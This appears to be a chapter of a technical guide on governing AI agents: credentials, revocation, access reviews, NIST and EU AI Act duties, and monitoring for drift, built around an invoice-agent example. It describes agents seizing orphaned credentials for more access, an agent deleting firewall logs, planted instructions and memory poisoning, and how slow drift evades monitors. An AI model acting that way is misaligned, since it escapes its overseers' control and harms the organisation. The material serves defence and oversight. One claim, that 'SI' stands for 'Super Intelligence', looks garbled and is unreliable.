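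### Shared and borrowed accounts

Employees often give agents their own passwords or run them on a laptop under their own login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticises both practices. In both cases the agent impersonates the employee, so the employee can no longer be held accountable for the actions logged under their name.

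Suppose the invoice agent shared one login with the twenty clerks. A log entry under that login, such as a changed account number, could have come from any of the 21. Changing the password to stop the agent would also lock out the clerks. An access review would be nearly useless, because the clerks' activity would make every permission look as if the agent needed it.

The agent has its own account in the accounting system but shares the clerks' role. Having its own account is better because the log separates its actions from the clerks'. However, an administrator can't remove a permission from the role without taking it from the clerks too.

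An agent can also gain access to a person's account by asking them for the password. The Model Context Protocol lets a server ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST points out that an agent could use this to obtain a password. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way. Staff need a rule against typing passwords into conversations with agents.

### From registration to retirement

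*Authorization Architectures* treats identity as something to manage over the agent's whole life. At registration, the organisation records a unique identifier, the owner, the issuer and the permitted users, tools and environments. The record should also cover the model, the memory stores, whether the agent may start sub-agents and the points where a person must give approval. Marsh's record from March has most of this but leaves out sub-agents.

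An agent needs a credential to prove who it is before anybody can safely issue it one. The solution is to use two separate credentials. The first proves only which program is running and where, so a thief who steals it can't use it to make payments. The second gives the agent authority, and the system issues it after checking the user, the policy and the requested action.

The kinds of credential differ in what they prove and how easily an organisation can withdraw them:

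| Credential | What it proves | How it ends | Weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The caller has a copy of the key | Somebody deletes it | Anyone with a copy can use it |
| OAuth token | A user or administrator granted an application certain permissions | It expires or somebody revokes it | "Send email" doesn't specify the task or the recipient |
| Proof-of-possession token | The caller also holds a private key | With the token or the key | It can't show that the action served an authorised purpose |
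| Workload identity | Which program is running | It is short-lived and easy to replace | It doesn't identify the person behind the task |

OAuth is the common standard for letting one application use another on somebody's behalf. It often uses two tokens, a short-lived access token and a refresh token that obtains new access tokens. A one-hour access token therefore gives little protection if a thief also has a refresh token that works for months.

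**Rotation** means replacing a credential before it causes trouble. The review favours a stable identity record combined with short-lived, narrow credentials. To replace a credential by hand, engineers should issue the new one, move the agent to it, confirm that the old one is no longer in use and revoke it so that the agent isn't left with two working credentials.

**Revocation** should leave the record intact, because an investigator may need it later. The review therefore distinguishes four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. For the invoice agent, the moves between them could be:

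```text
registered            -- owner approves -->       active
active                -- revocation trigger -->   suspended
suspended             -- review passed -->        active
active or suspended   -- purpose has ended -->    retired
```

An agent that is registered but not yet active should have no authority to act, and neither should one that is suspended or retired. The review lists eight triggers for revocation, which call for different responses:

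| Trigger | Response for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Task completed, or workflow cancelled | End the task's tokens and keep the identity active |
| Tool removed | Revoke any credential that only this tool used |
| Instructions or model changed | Issue new credentials with the new baseline and revoke the old ones |
| Memory poisoned, or planted instructions detected | Suspend the agent, starting with its bank credential |
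| Credential leaked | Revoke it at once and search the logs for its use |
| Abnormal pattern of calls | Suspend the agent while somebody investigates |

Revoking credentials after a change of model stops a forgotten copy of the old agent from continuing to operate with valid keys. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions requires only a new signature on the baseline. The review's states and triggers are sensible design advice, but they come from a survey of other people's work, and nobody has compared them with alternatives in live organisations.

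### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026 NIST asked for public comment on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, put these questions, among others:

- Which details are essential to an agent's identity, and should they be fixed or change with each task?
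- What counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how should organisations issue, update and revoke its keys?
- How can an organisation grant the least necessary access when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do?
- Can permissions change automatically when an agent gains new tools or data?
- How can an agent prove its authority for a particular action, and how should delegation work?
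- How can logs resist tampering and connect each action to a human authorisation?

The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has most control, and leaves out unknown agents from elsewhere. SCIM, one of the standards under consideration, automatically creates, updates and removes accounts across several systems. It could remove a retired agent's accounts from all of those systems at once, though it doesn't check logins or decide what an agent may do.

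The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The August blog post, which drew on these comments, warned against shared credentials, borrowed accounts, long-lived keys, broad permissions and too many approval requests. It also noted that an agent pursuing a goal may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. An unused key is therefore a risk even if no outsider knows about it.

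On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised its general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, and address government agencies and cloud providers. In October Booth (2026) and three colleagues continued the blog series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

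NIST has not yet published the practice guide promised in the concept paper, with worked examples built from commercial products. The project page at NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has a summary of the comments, and NCCoE is still inviting more. The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". Organisations can follow the advice on tokens today, but NIST has not yet given them a tested design for agents.

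### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. It held OAuth tokens for those companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records, so that it could pass enquiries to sales staff. Salesloft, which owns Drift, said that attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attackers later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

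Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers used these tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025 to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Google also found that the attackers had used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

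Customers' passwords and login checks offered no protection, because a token stands for a login that has already succeeded. Binding the tokens to a private key would have helped only if Drift had kept that key where the attackers couldn't reach it. Customers could have limited the loss by giving Drift fewer permissions, and those who no longer used Drift could have disconnected it.

The stolen data still posed a risk after Drift's tokens were revoked, because customers had pasted other secrets into their support cases. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its API tokens in the data and replaced them all. After a theft like this, an owner has to revoke both the integration's credentials and every secret the integration could read.

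### Agents whose owner has left

When an employee leaves, the personnel department normally tells IT to close their accounts. An agent has no personnel file, so its accounts stay open when its owner leaves unless somebody has linked them to that owner. The simplest safeguard is to compare the owners in the agent inventory daily with the list of current staff and their posts. Checking posts catches owners who move to another division, as Marsh does, and so remain on the staff list.

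Surveys are a poor guide to how common ownerless agents are. The Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security survey described earlier counted agents unknown to IT, so it could include agents with attentive owners and miss registered agents whose owners have left. Token Security also sells identity security products, so it has an interest in high figures. A company can get a more useful figure by counting its own ownerless agents, which it can do in an afternoon if it has an inventory.

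### How to review access

The review should start from the systems that issue credentials, because the agent's settings list only the ones it currently uses. A reviewer then takes these steps:

1. Ask each issuing system for every live credential connected with the agent.
2. Find the owner, and ask a manager whether the company still wants the work done.
3. List the permissions each credential carries and those the agent has used since the last review.
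4. Compare both lists with the agent's written purpose.
5. Remove what the purpose doesn't require, and run the agent's test tasks again.
6. Revoke replaced credentials and test that they have stopped working.

The fourth step is necessary because use and need are different things:

| | The purpose requires it | The purpose doesn't require it |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Keep it | Remove it and find out why the agent used it |
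| Unused | Keep it, or grant it only when needed | Remove it |

A permission can be necessary even if the log contains no use of it. Suppose an agent needs one about twice a year, at unpredictable times. The chance that a 90-day log contains no use at all is:

```text
e^(−2 × 90/365) ≈ 0.61
```

A reviewer who removed everything unused for 90 days would therefore remove this permission about 61% of the time. The risk is higher for seasonal work, because a log that covers March to September can't include anything that happens only in January. Some systems also log changes but not reads, so a permission may look unused even if the agent uses it every day.

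The system can grant a permission for rare but necessary work when a task requires it and withdraw it afterwards. This leaves fewer permissions for an attacker to steal, but it adds delays and approval requests. If an agent works at night, somebody has to decide in advance whether it should wait until morning for approval.

### Testing that revocation works

OpenAI notes that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations, a distinction that is easy to miss in an emergency. A token that another service already holds may remain valid after the task ends, and work already under way may continue after the credential is revoked. Many services also check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer, so they continue to accept a revoked token until it expires.

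Stored "allow" decisions, which the Five Eyes agencies warned about, can prolong access further. Suppose an access token lasts 60 minutes and a gateway remembers each decision for 15 minutes without rechecking the token:

```text
Minute 0     The system issues an access token, and somebody then
             revokes the agent's access
Minute 59    The agent makes a call; the gateway stores "allow"
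Minute 74    The stored decision expires
```

The company may believe that it cut off the agent immediately, even though the agent could act for another 74 minutes. To measure the real delay, an engineer can create a credential that only reads test data, start a task with it, let every server and sub-agent obtain its own token, and then revoke the original. The engineer then repeats a harmless call through each route every minute until all of them fail. The delay is the time from the revocation until the last route fails.

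The company can't inspect tokens held by the bank or the software vendor. *Authorization Architectures* lists how quickly partner organisations learn of a revocation as an unsolved problem. The company can still test a revocation from outside by checking whether calls through the partner's server fail.

### Reviewing the invoice agent's four credentials

On 14 September Marsh starts work in another division. The daily comparison shows that Marsh, the invoice agent's owner, no longer works in accounts payable, and her deputy, Daniel Okafor, begins a review. The finance director confirms that the company still wants the agent, makes Okafor its owner and names a senior clerk, Ines Costa, as the new deputy. IT removes Marsh's power to approve changes to the agent.

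| Credential | Granted | Used since March | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model key | Every model on the supplier's service, with no expiry | One model | Replace the key |
| Accounting account | 14 permissions of the clerk role | 3 | Create a separate role with 4 |
| Mailbox token | Every mailbox that Marsh can open | The invoice mailbox | Replace it with the agent's own access |
| Bank certificate | Schedule, list and cancel transfers | Schedule and list | Remove the permission to cancel |

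**The model key** belongs to the account of a contractor who helped set up the agent and left in May. The supplier's usage records also include requests from a second computer, which is running an engineer's forgotten test script. IT creates a new key under a company account, moves the agent to it and revokes the old one. The script stops working, which confirms that the revocation succeeded. The new key is also static, so Okafor sets a date in December to replace it.

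**In the accounting system**, the agent has used three permissions: reading orders, reading the supplier register and marking invoices as matched. Of the eleven unused permissions, Okafor keeps the one that lets the agent read orders from the previous financial year. The agent will need it in January, when suppliers send late invoices for December orders. Okafor removes the other ten, including the permission to change suppliers' bank details. The clerks' role does not change.

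The mailbox token is the most urgent problem. Marsh connected the agent through her own login in March, so the token gives it access to whatever she can open. As soon as her new division gives her access to its mailboxes, the agent can read those too, even though nobody has changed the agent. IT gives the agent's own account access to the invoice mailbox only and revokes the old token. The refresh token fails immediately, but the last access token works for another 41 minutes. Okafor also notes in the agent's record that it acted under Marsh's name from 16 March to 14 September, because an investigator might otherwise blame Marsh for something the agent did.

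**The bank certificate** only works with a private key on the company's server, so a thief couldn't use a copy of the certificate alone. The agent doesn't need permission to cancel transfers, because cancelling isn't part of its purpose and clerks can do it on the bank's website. The fact that the agent has never cancelled a transfer wouldn't be a sufficient reason to remove the permission. To test revocation without moving money, IT asks the bank for a second certificate that can only list transfers. After the bank revokes it, requests to list transfers fail within two minutes.

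The test also shows that transfers the agent has already scheduled stay in the bank's queue even after its bank certificate is revoked. Okafor therefore updates the emergency procedure to require whoever revokes the certificate to also ask a clerk to check the queue and cancel any suspicious payment by hand. Finally, he signs a new baseline that gives each of the four credentials its own owner and renewal date.

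## Monitoring the running agent for drift

Okafor's new baseline records what the invoice agent consists of and may do, but not how it normally behaves. He has to monitor both its configuration and its behaviour. A program can check the configuration exactly against the baseline, for example by comparing the hash of the instructions with the approved one, but it can compare behaviour only statistically. If the agent passes 8% of invoices to a clerk one week and 11% the next, it may have changed, or suppliers may have sent more blurred scans. Behaviour also can't show whether an agent is authorised, which Canale and Soulis describe as a matter of identity and policy.

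### Comparing the configuration while the agent runs

The nightly comparison can leave a changed component in use for a day. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose more frequent checks for agents in banks, depending on a risk score:

```text
risk = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score

Tier 1: 28.5 or more
Tier 2: 15.2 to 28.5
Tier 3: below 15.2
```

Impact scores range from 1 to 10, autonomy scores range from 1 to 5, and the tool score has a maximum of 20. For tier 1, a program compares the hash of the running instructions with the approved hash at every call and checks the model version hourly. It does both checks daily for tier 2 and weekly for tier 3. If the instructions don't match, it suspends the agent until someone reviews the change.

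Suppose the company rates the invoice agent 7 for impact and 4 for autonomy, the level at which nobody reviews routine actions. Whatever tools the agent has, its score is then between 16.8 and 24.8, which is tier 2. A daily check of its instructions and permissions is too slow, as it is for tool definitions. Hashing a page of instructions takes almost no time, so the company should do it before every task. It should also query the agent's permissions every hour.

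An exact comparison can still raise an unnecessary alarm if somebody approves a change but forgets to record it. This is easy to resolve because the alarm identifies the component. More seriously, a supplier can change a hosted model without changing its name, and only the response tests described earlier can detect this.

### Records for reconstructing an action

When a payment turns out to be wrong, an investigator needs to know which version of the agent made it, under whose authority and on what information. One record for the invoice agent could look like this:

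```text
time:       6 October 2026, 09:14:22
task:       invoice 20931, started by the mailbox schedule
baseline:   7, configuration check passed at 09:14:20
model:      dated version returned by the supplier
identity:   invoice agent's own account
tool:       schedule_payment, definition c46b
arguments:  supplier 1182, €3,410
sources:    invoice 20931, order 7719, memory entry 264
approval:   not required (registered supplier, below €5,000)
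result:     accepted, transfer 55817
previous:   8e1d
```

The baseline number stands for all the component versions, so the record stays short. The sources matter because a planted instruction usually arrives in a document or a memory entry. As in the inventory, no field should be blank, so the approval line contains "not required".

The last line is the hash of the previous record. Anyone who alters or deletes an old record breaks the chain of hashes, unless they can also rewrite every later record. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, therefore recommends storing the log on a different machine.

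The agent should not be able to edit its own log. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, someone asks an agent that installs software patches to also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them. For the invoice agent, the surrounding software should write the records.

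Many designs also store the model's written reasoning. This can help an investigator form a theory, but Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research showing that it does not always faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. The tool call and its result are stronger evidence.

### Building a behavioural baseline

*SoK* suggests measuring the mix of tools an agent calls and the rate, arguments and cost of those calls. For the invoice agent, useful measures include the number of tool calls per invoice, the share of invoices passed to clerks and the total paid each day.

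The baseline should contain only runs that the company has good reason to trust. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a baseline from successful runs of customer-service tasks and scored each new run by its distance from them. They set the alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of the trusted runs' scores, so about one good run in ten would raise an alarm.

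Several signals for detecting failure were tested on 660 runs, of which only 64 had succeeded. Each signal was judged by how often it scored a failed run higher than a successful one, which guessing would do half the time. The model's internal activations did so 79% of the time, the number of steps 72% and the wording of the conversation 55%. A language model asked to judge the runs was useless because it called 99% of them failures. Owners of agents that run on hosted models can't read the activations, so they have to rely on the weaker signals. Wording is particularly unreliable. In a related test, it scored 81% when one model played the customer and 55% when another did.

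The period over which the monitor averages, called the **window**, determines which changes it can detect. Suppose the invoice agent handles 100 invoices a day and normally passes 8% to clerks, and the monitor raises an alarm when that share is more than two standard deviations above normal.

| | 1-day window | 10-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm above | 13.4% | 9.7% |
| One bad day at 16% | 16%, alarm | 8.8%, no alarm |
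| Lasting rise to 11% | About 11%, usually no alarm | Alarm on about the sixth day |

The company needs both windows because each misses a change that the other detects. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) found a similar limit when monitoring panels of language models. A change that filled a tenth of the window scored 0.036, barely above the noise level of 0.033, while one that filled a fifth scored 0.074. A longer window also delays the first possible alarm. One monitor in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) needed 40 turns before it could raise an alarm, but the first change came at turn 34.

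**The threshold** depends on workload as well as statistics. The one-day alarm above would go off by chance six or seven times a year. In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) set the threshold by the number of alerts that analysts have time to review. But a strict threshold may catch few changes. In one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History*, standard change detectors tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate caught at most 6.7% of changes, hardly better than chance.

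### How slow change escapes

A monitor that compares recent behaviour with the weeks just before can miss slow drift. Suppose the invoice agent pays 70% of invoices without involving a clerk, and the effect of its memory raises that share by half a point a week. The drift puts each week's figure only 0.75 points above the average of the previous two weeks, and chance alone often produces differences of several points. After six months the agent pays 83% without a clerk, and the drift has probably never triggered an alarm. If the monitor used a baseline fixed at the start, the rise would pass a five-point threshold after about ten weeks.

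In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) proves that rules which check one action at a time can't determine whether an agent's overall behaviour is still what its owner approved, and argues for measuring behaviour against a fixed baseline. In one 300-step simulation, the share of calls to read-only tools fell from 72% in the first 50 steps to 26% in the last 50. The rules recorded no violation, while the distance from the baseline rose from 0.15 to 0.22. Across four kinds of experiment, the method detected drift 9 to 258 steps after it began.

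The two forbidden tools in that simulation were not among the six the agent could call, so the absence of violations is less impressive than it sounds. The proof also doesn't cover rules about totals, such as a daily limit on payments. Still, the proof is a good reason not to treat a clean record of individual checks as evidence that nothing has changed.

A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because it keeps raising alarms after a legitimate change such as the arrival of Polish invoices. The company should therefore keep both a fixed baseline, replaced only when Okafor signs a new one, and a moving baseline to detect sudden changes. Ghantasala and colleagues give 14 days as an example of a moving window and exclude flagged events from it until somebody has resolved them. Otherwise, a two-week attack would be counted as normal behaviour. Their work concerns logins rather than agents,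 and their own detector did slightly worse than two simple methods on real attack data, so their rules are sensible practice but not a proven way to catch attackers.

### Recursive Governance

Narayanan and Nagaraj combine a fixed baseline with a moving window of recent runs. Their monitor works on the agent's written reasoning:

1. Collect reasoning from approved test runs: at least 500 for a tier 1 agent, 200 for tier 2 and 50 for tier 3. The tests must cover the agent's real range of tasks, and people must check at least 10% of the runs.
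2. Convert each text into a vector and average the vectors. This average is the baseline, which the paper calls the Golden Path.
3. Average the vectors of the latest 100 live runs in the same way.
4. Calculate the drift score, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages. Zero means that they point in the same direction.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold δ, put the agent under review. If it exceeds 1.5δ, or nobody resolves the review in time, quarantine the agent and every agent that depends on it. The time limit is 2, 5 or 14 days, depending on the tier.

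To set δ, a program draws two random samples from the approved runs, one as large as the baseline and one as large as the live window, and calculates the drift score between them. It repeats this 1,000 times. For tier 1, δ is the value that only 5% of these scores exceed.

The sample sizes matter a great deal. A common shortcut splits the 500 approved runs into two halves and compares those. The typical distance between two averages grows with the sum of 1 divided by each sample size:

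```text
Two halves of 250:              1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008
Baseline of 500, window of 100: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012
```

Live scores are therefore about 1.5 times as large as the scores used to set the threshold, even if nothing has changed. In the simulation, the shortcut flagged healthy tier 1 agents about 90% of the time.

**A change of model voids the baseline.** The new model may word its reasoning differently, so comparing its runs with the old average could raise false alarms or miss real drift. The design suspends the agent at once, clears the window of live runs and builds a new baseline and threshold. Tier 1 and 2 agents can't get a waiver. For a planned replacement, the company can collect the new model's runs while the old one is still working. After an unplanned change, clerks would have to process the invoices until the agent had passed its tests again. Suspension is reasonable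 for an agent that moves money, but it may be excessive for one that only searches documents.

The evidence for the design is thin. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents using artificial vectors, with no language model or real reasoning. The monitor passed all ten healthy agents and quarantined all seven altered ones, whose scores were 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The simulated drift was large and therefore easy to detect. The result supports the threshold calculation but doesn't show how well the monitor would work on a live agent. The monitor is also poor at detecting single attacks because it averages across runs, and one harmful run in 100 hardly moves the average.

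### Results from tests and from Uber

Other detectors examine each run separately. The table shows results on the benchmarks ADR-Bench, AgentDojo and AgentDrift. Uber based ADR-Bench partly on its own agents' activity. AgentDojo contains recorded attacks through planted instructions, while AgentDrift contains synthetic attacks.

| Detector | What it reads | Benchmark | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
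|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR (Uber) | Whole session, tool code, company policies | ADR-Bench | 67% | 0% |
| ADR (Uber) | The same | AgentDojo | 100% | 5% |
| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | Text, checked by a model and fixed rules | ADR-Bench | 19% | 15% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | The user's request and the agent's actions | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% |
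| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% |
| Trained sequence model | Order of tool calls, lengths of results | AgentDrift | 68% | 5% |

The ADR and LlamaFirewall figures come from *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026). The false-alarm rate of AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, was about eight times as high on one benchmark as on another. Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo. New tools also cause a trained detector to raise more false alarms. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools, the false-alarm rate of one such detector, a sequence model, rose from 5% to 74%. A company should therefore measure false alarms on its own agent's work, and again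 whenever it approves new tools.

Detecting harmful memory entries is also difficult. On the hardest benchmark in *DriftGuard* (2026), the best existing method scored only about three times as high as random ranking.

ADR provides the best evidence from live use. Uber ran it for more than ten months on over 7,200 computers, and it eventually processed more than 10,000 sessions a day, mostly from coding agents. A model that is cheap to run screens every session and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, which can look up a tool's source code, known attacks and company policy. Of the alerts that reached human reviewers, 34% were real problems, 17% were real but harmless, mainly because Uber's own security testers had caused them, and 49% were false. The paper doesn't give the number of alerts or the share of real problems that ADR missed. On ADR-Bench, ADR caught only one of five attacks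 that abused permissions, the kind that become possible when an agent's role gradually widens.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, 5 of which are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

```text
True alerts:   5 × 0.90      = 4.5
False alerts:  9,995 × 0.01  ≈ 100
Alerts that are right: 4.5/(4.5 + 100) ≈ 4%
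```

At ten minutes an alert, reviewers would spend more than 17 hours a day to find four or five harmful sessions. Improving the detection rate would hardly reduce this work, because nearly all of it comes from harmless sessions. Monitoring fewer sessions would reduce it much more. For example, 400 of the sessions might include a consequential action, such as paying money, changing permissions or sending data outside the company, and these might contain 4 of the 5 harmful ones.

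| Monitoring | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| All sessions, 99% detection | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| All sessions, 0.1% false alarms | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 400 consequential sessions | 3.6 | 4 | 48% |
| 400 consequential sessions, 3.3% false alarms | 3.6 | 13 | 22% |

The last row is probably more realistic, because harmless sessions with consequential actions can look much like attacks. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged deliberately difficult harmless runs 3.3 times as often as ordinary ones. Narrowing also means the monitor no longer examines the fifth harmful session, so the company still needs logs of the other 9,600 sessions, and somebody should review a random sample of them.

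ADR raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, which at Uber's volume would mean 100 false alerts a day. Uber got its best precision from a much narrower check, which searches for passwords and keys before a prompt leaves the computer. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. Li and colleagues added this check because ADR, which collects records hourly, often found leaks only after the credentials had left the company.

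The problem is worse for a small agent. The invoice agent handles about 25,000 invoices a year. If two are fraudulent, the same detector would produce about 250 false alerts and probably catch both frauds. An exact rule would be more useful, such as holding every payment to an account that somebody changed in the past 30 days.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend using behavioural scores to rank runs rather than to raise alarms. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this as a way to find runs in which an agent reported success but had failed. Reviewing the 10% of runs with the highest scores found 72% of these failures, and half of the reviewed runs were failures. The best language-model judge found 13% with the same effort. Ines Costa could review the ten highest-scoring invoices each day, which would keep her workload fixed however the scores change.

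### What each alarm should lead to

An alarm is useful only if somebody has decided in advance what it will trigger. *SoK* recommends reducing an agent's freedom in steps. The software can make the agent simulate its actions, require a person's approval, or revoke its short-lived credentials, while preserving the session for investigators. For the invoice agent, the responses could be:

| Alarm | Immediate response | Who does what next |
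|---|---|---|
| A tool or permission differs from the baseline | Block that tool or permission | Okafor approves or rejects the change |
| The instructions differ | Suspend the agent | Okafor finds out who edited them |
| The model version differs | Suspend the agent | An engineer repeats the tests and builds a new behavioural baseline |
| The agent tries to pay an unregistered supplier | Hold the invoice | An engineer looks for planted text and checks other invoices from that sender |
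| A behavioural measure passes its threshold | Keep the agent running | Costa reviews 20 recent cases within two days |
| It passes 1.5 times the threshold, or the review is late | Require a clerk's approval for every payment | An engineer looks for the cause |
| Log records stop arriving | Stop payments | IT restores the log and compares the gap with the bank's records |

The exact alarms justify a stronger automatic response than the statistical ones because they are rarely wrong about what has changed. A company that suspended its agent after every unusual week would soon raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. Whoever closes an alarm should record the cause so the company can calculate what share of its alarms are real and adjust the threshold accordingly.

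### Privacy and storage

Detailed logs collect sensitive material in one place. The invoice agent's logs could contain bank details, names, email text and the clerks' comments, and a thief might find them more useful than the mailbox. Uber automatically removes passwords and tokens where it can, encrypts the data in transit, lets only security staff read it and keeps it for 13 months. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before it went live.

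Narayanan and Nagaraj cite seven years as a typical retention period for banks. If each of 10,000 daily sessions takes up 200 kilobytes, the logs grow by 2 gigabytes a day:

```text
13 months:  395 days × 2 GB    = 790 GB
7 years:    2,555 days × 2 GB  ≈ 5.1 TB
```

Disk space for logs is cheap, but searching the logs, protecting them and answering requests about personal data cost more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that much of what agents log is repetitive, which makes it harder to find the important parts.

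An operator can store less by keeping a hash of an argument or document instead of its content, as *SoK* suggests for tool calls. An investigator who has the original invoice can then confirm that the agent read that version. But if the original is gone, the investigator can't recover its contents from the hash. Hashes also give little privacy for short values such as payment amounts, because anyone can hash every likely amount and look for a match.

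The company could keep the invoice agent's full records, including document text and reasoning, for 90 days. It could keep the short record shown earlier for as long as it keeps payment records. The mailbox and accounting system already hold the invoices and orders, so the log needs only their numbers and hashes. If an investigation starts, Okafor can order IT to preserve the full records for the affected period before they expire.

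## Deciding when to re-authorise and what the review must settle

Most of the invoice agent's alarms lead to a decision about one component. No alarm goes off when the company stops needing the agent, or when ten approved changes together make it riskier than any one of them did. Okafor therefore also needs to review the whole agent on fixed dates. These reviews find most changes late, but they take place even when nobody notices an event that should have triggered one.

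### Ongoing authorisation in US agencies

US federal agencies used to reauthorise each information system every three years, or sooner after a significant change. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) describes a replacement in which a senior official reviews current security information at short intervals, and whenever a defined event occurs, and decides each time whether the risk of running the system is still acceptable. In the paper's example, the official does this weekly for high-impact systems, every two weeks for moderate-impact systems and monthly for low-impact systems. These short intervals are feasible because software keeps the information up to date, so nobody has to repeat the original assessment.

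NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* replaced that guidance in December 2018 and keeps the same approach. It allows ongoing authorisation only for a system that has passed a complete first review, in an organisation that already monitors its controls at set frequencies, so a team can't skip an agent's first review by promising to watch it closely. NIST also warns that ongoing authorisation isn't practical while people do a substantial part of the monitoring by hand. An owner without a nightly comparison or behavioural monitoring should therefore put a fixed end date on every approval.

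The events on NIST's list include new information about threats, a rise in problems found by monitoring, a new business requirement, a change in the supply chain and a change of the official who signs the authorisation. The list also includes a significant change to the system, meaning one likely to have a real effect on its security or privacy. Each organisation has to write its own criteria for a significant change. NIST's examples, such as a new operating system or a modified network port, don't include models, tool descriptions, skills or memory, so an agent's owner has to add them.

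When an event prompts a review, NIST advises reviewers to examine only the controls that the change affects and to reuse earlier results for the rest. A breach or a failure of the monitoring may justify a full review.

The framework has a separate kind of approval for services that another organisation runs. The customer reads the provider's security records, accepts the risk to its own data, and makes sure the provider will report significant changes. Okafor could approve the bank's payment server in a similar way, using an audit report and a contract that requires notice of changes. He would still need the technical checks, because the bank might forget to give notice.

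### Duties under the EU AI Act

NIST's framework is for US agencies and is voluntary for other organisations. The EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life (post-market monitoring). They must also repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

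In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed much of this. As of December 2026 the dates are:

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as employment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |
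| Commission guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template | Due by 2 September 2027 |

Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text on application dates, does not list the article on post-market monitoring among the postponed parts, so the monitoring duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

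Maintenance can bring an older system under the Act. Apart from systems for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An owner planning a major redesign should therefore first check when the rules start to apply.

It is often hard to tell whether a change is substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for screening job applicants. Its staff start using the system to assess employees for promotion, feed it attendance and performance data, and add analysis of video recordings. Unless the first assessment covered these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether smaller changes count, such as retraining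 on the latest year of applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist or moving to a newer underlying model.

A provider that describes its planned changes broadly in the first assessment will have fewer assessments to repeat. There is the same temptation to write an authorisation baseline broadly. If Marsh had approved "any newer version of the same model" in March, she would not have been asked to decide on any version change. In June the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

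Another of CERRE's examples shows that a review of one system can be too narrow. A hospital's ward monitor sets its alarm thresholds using a risk class that another supplier's system gives each patient before surgery. That supplier recalibrates its system in a routine update that it had declared in advance. The update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, but the ward monitor may now work less well even though nobody has changed the monitor itself.

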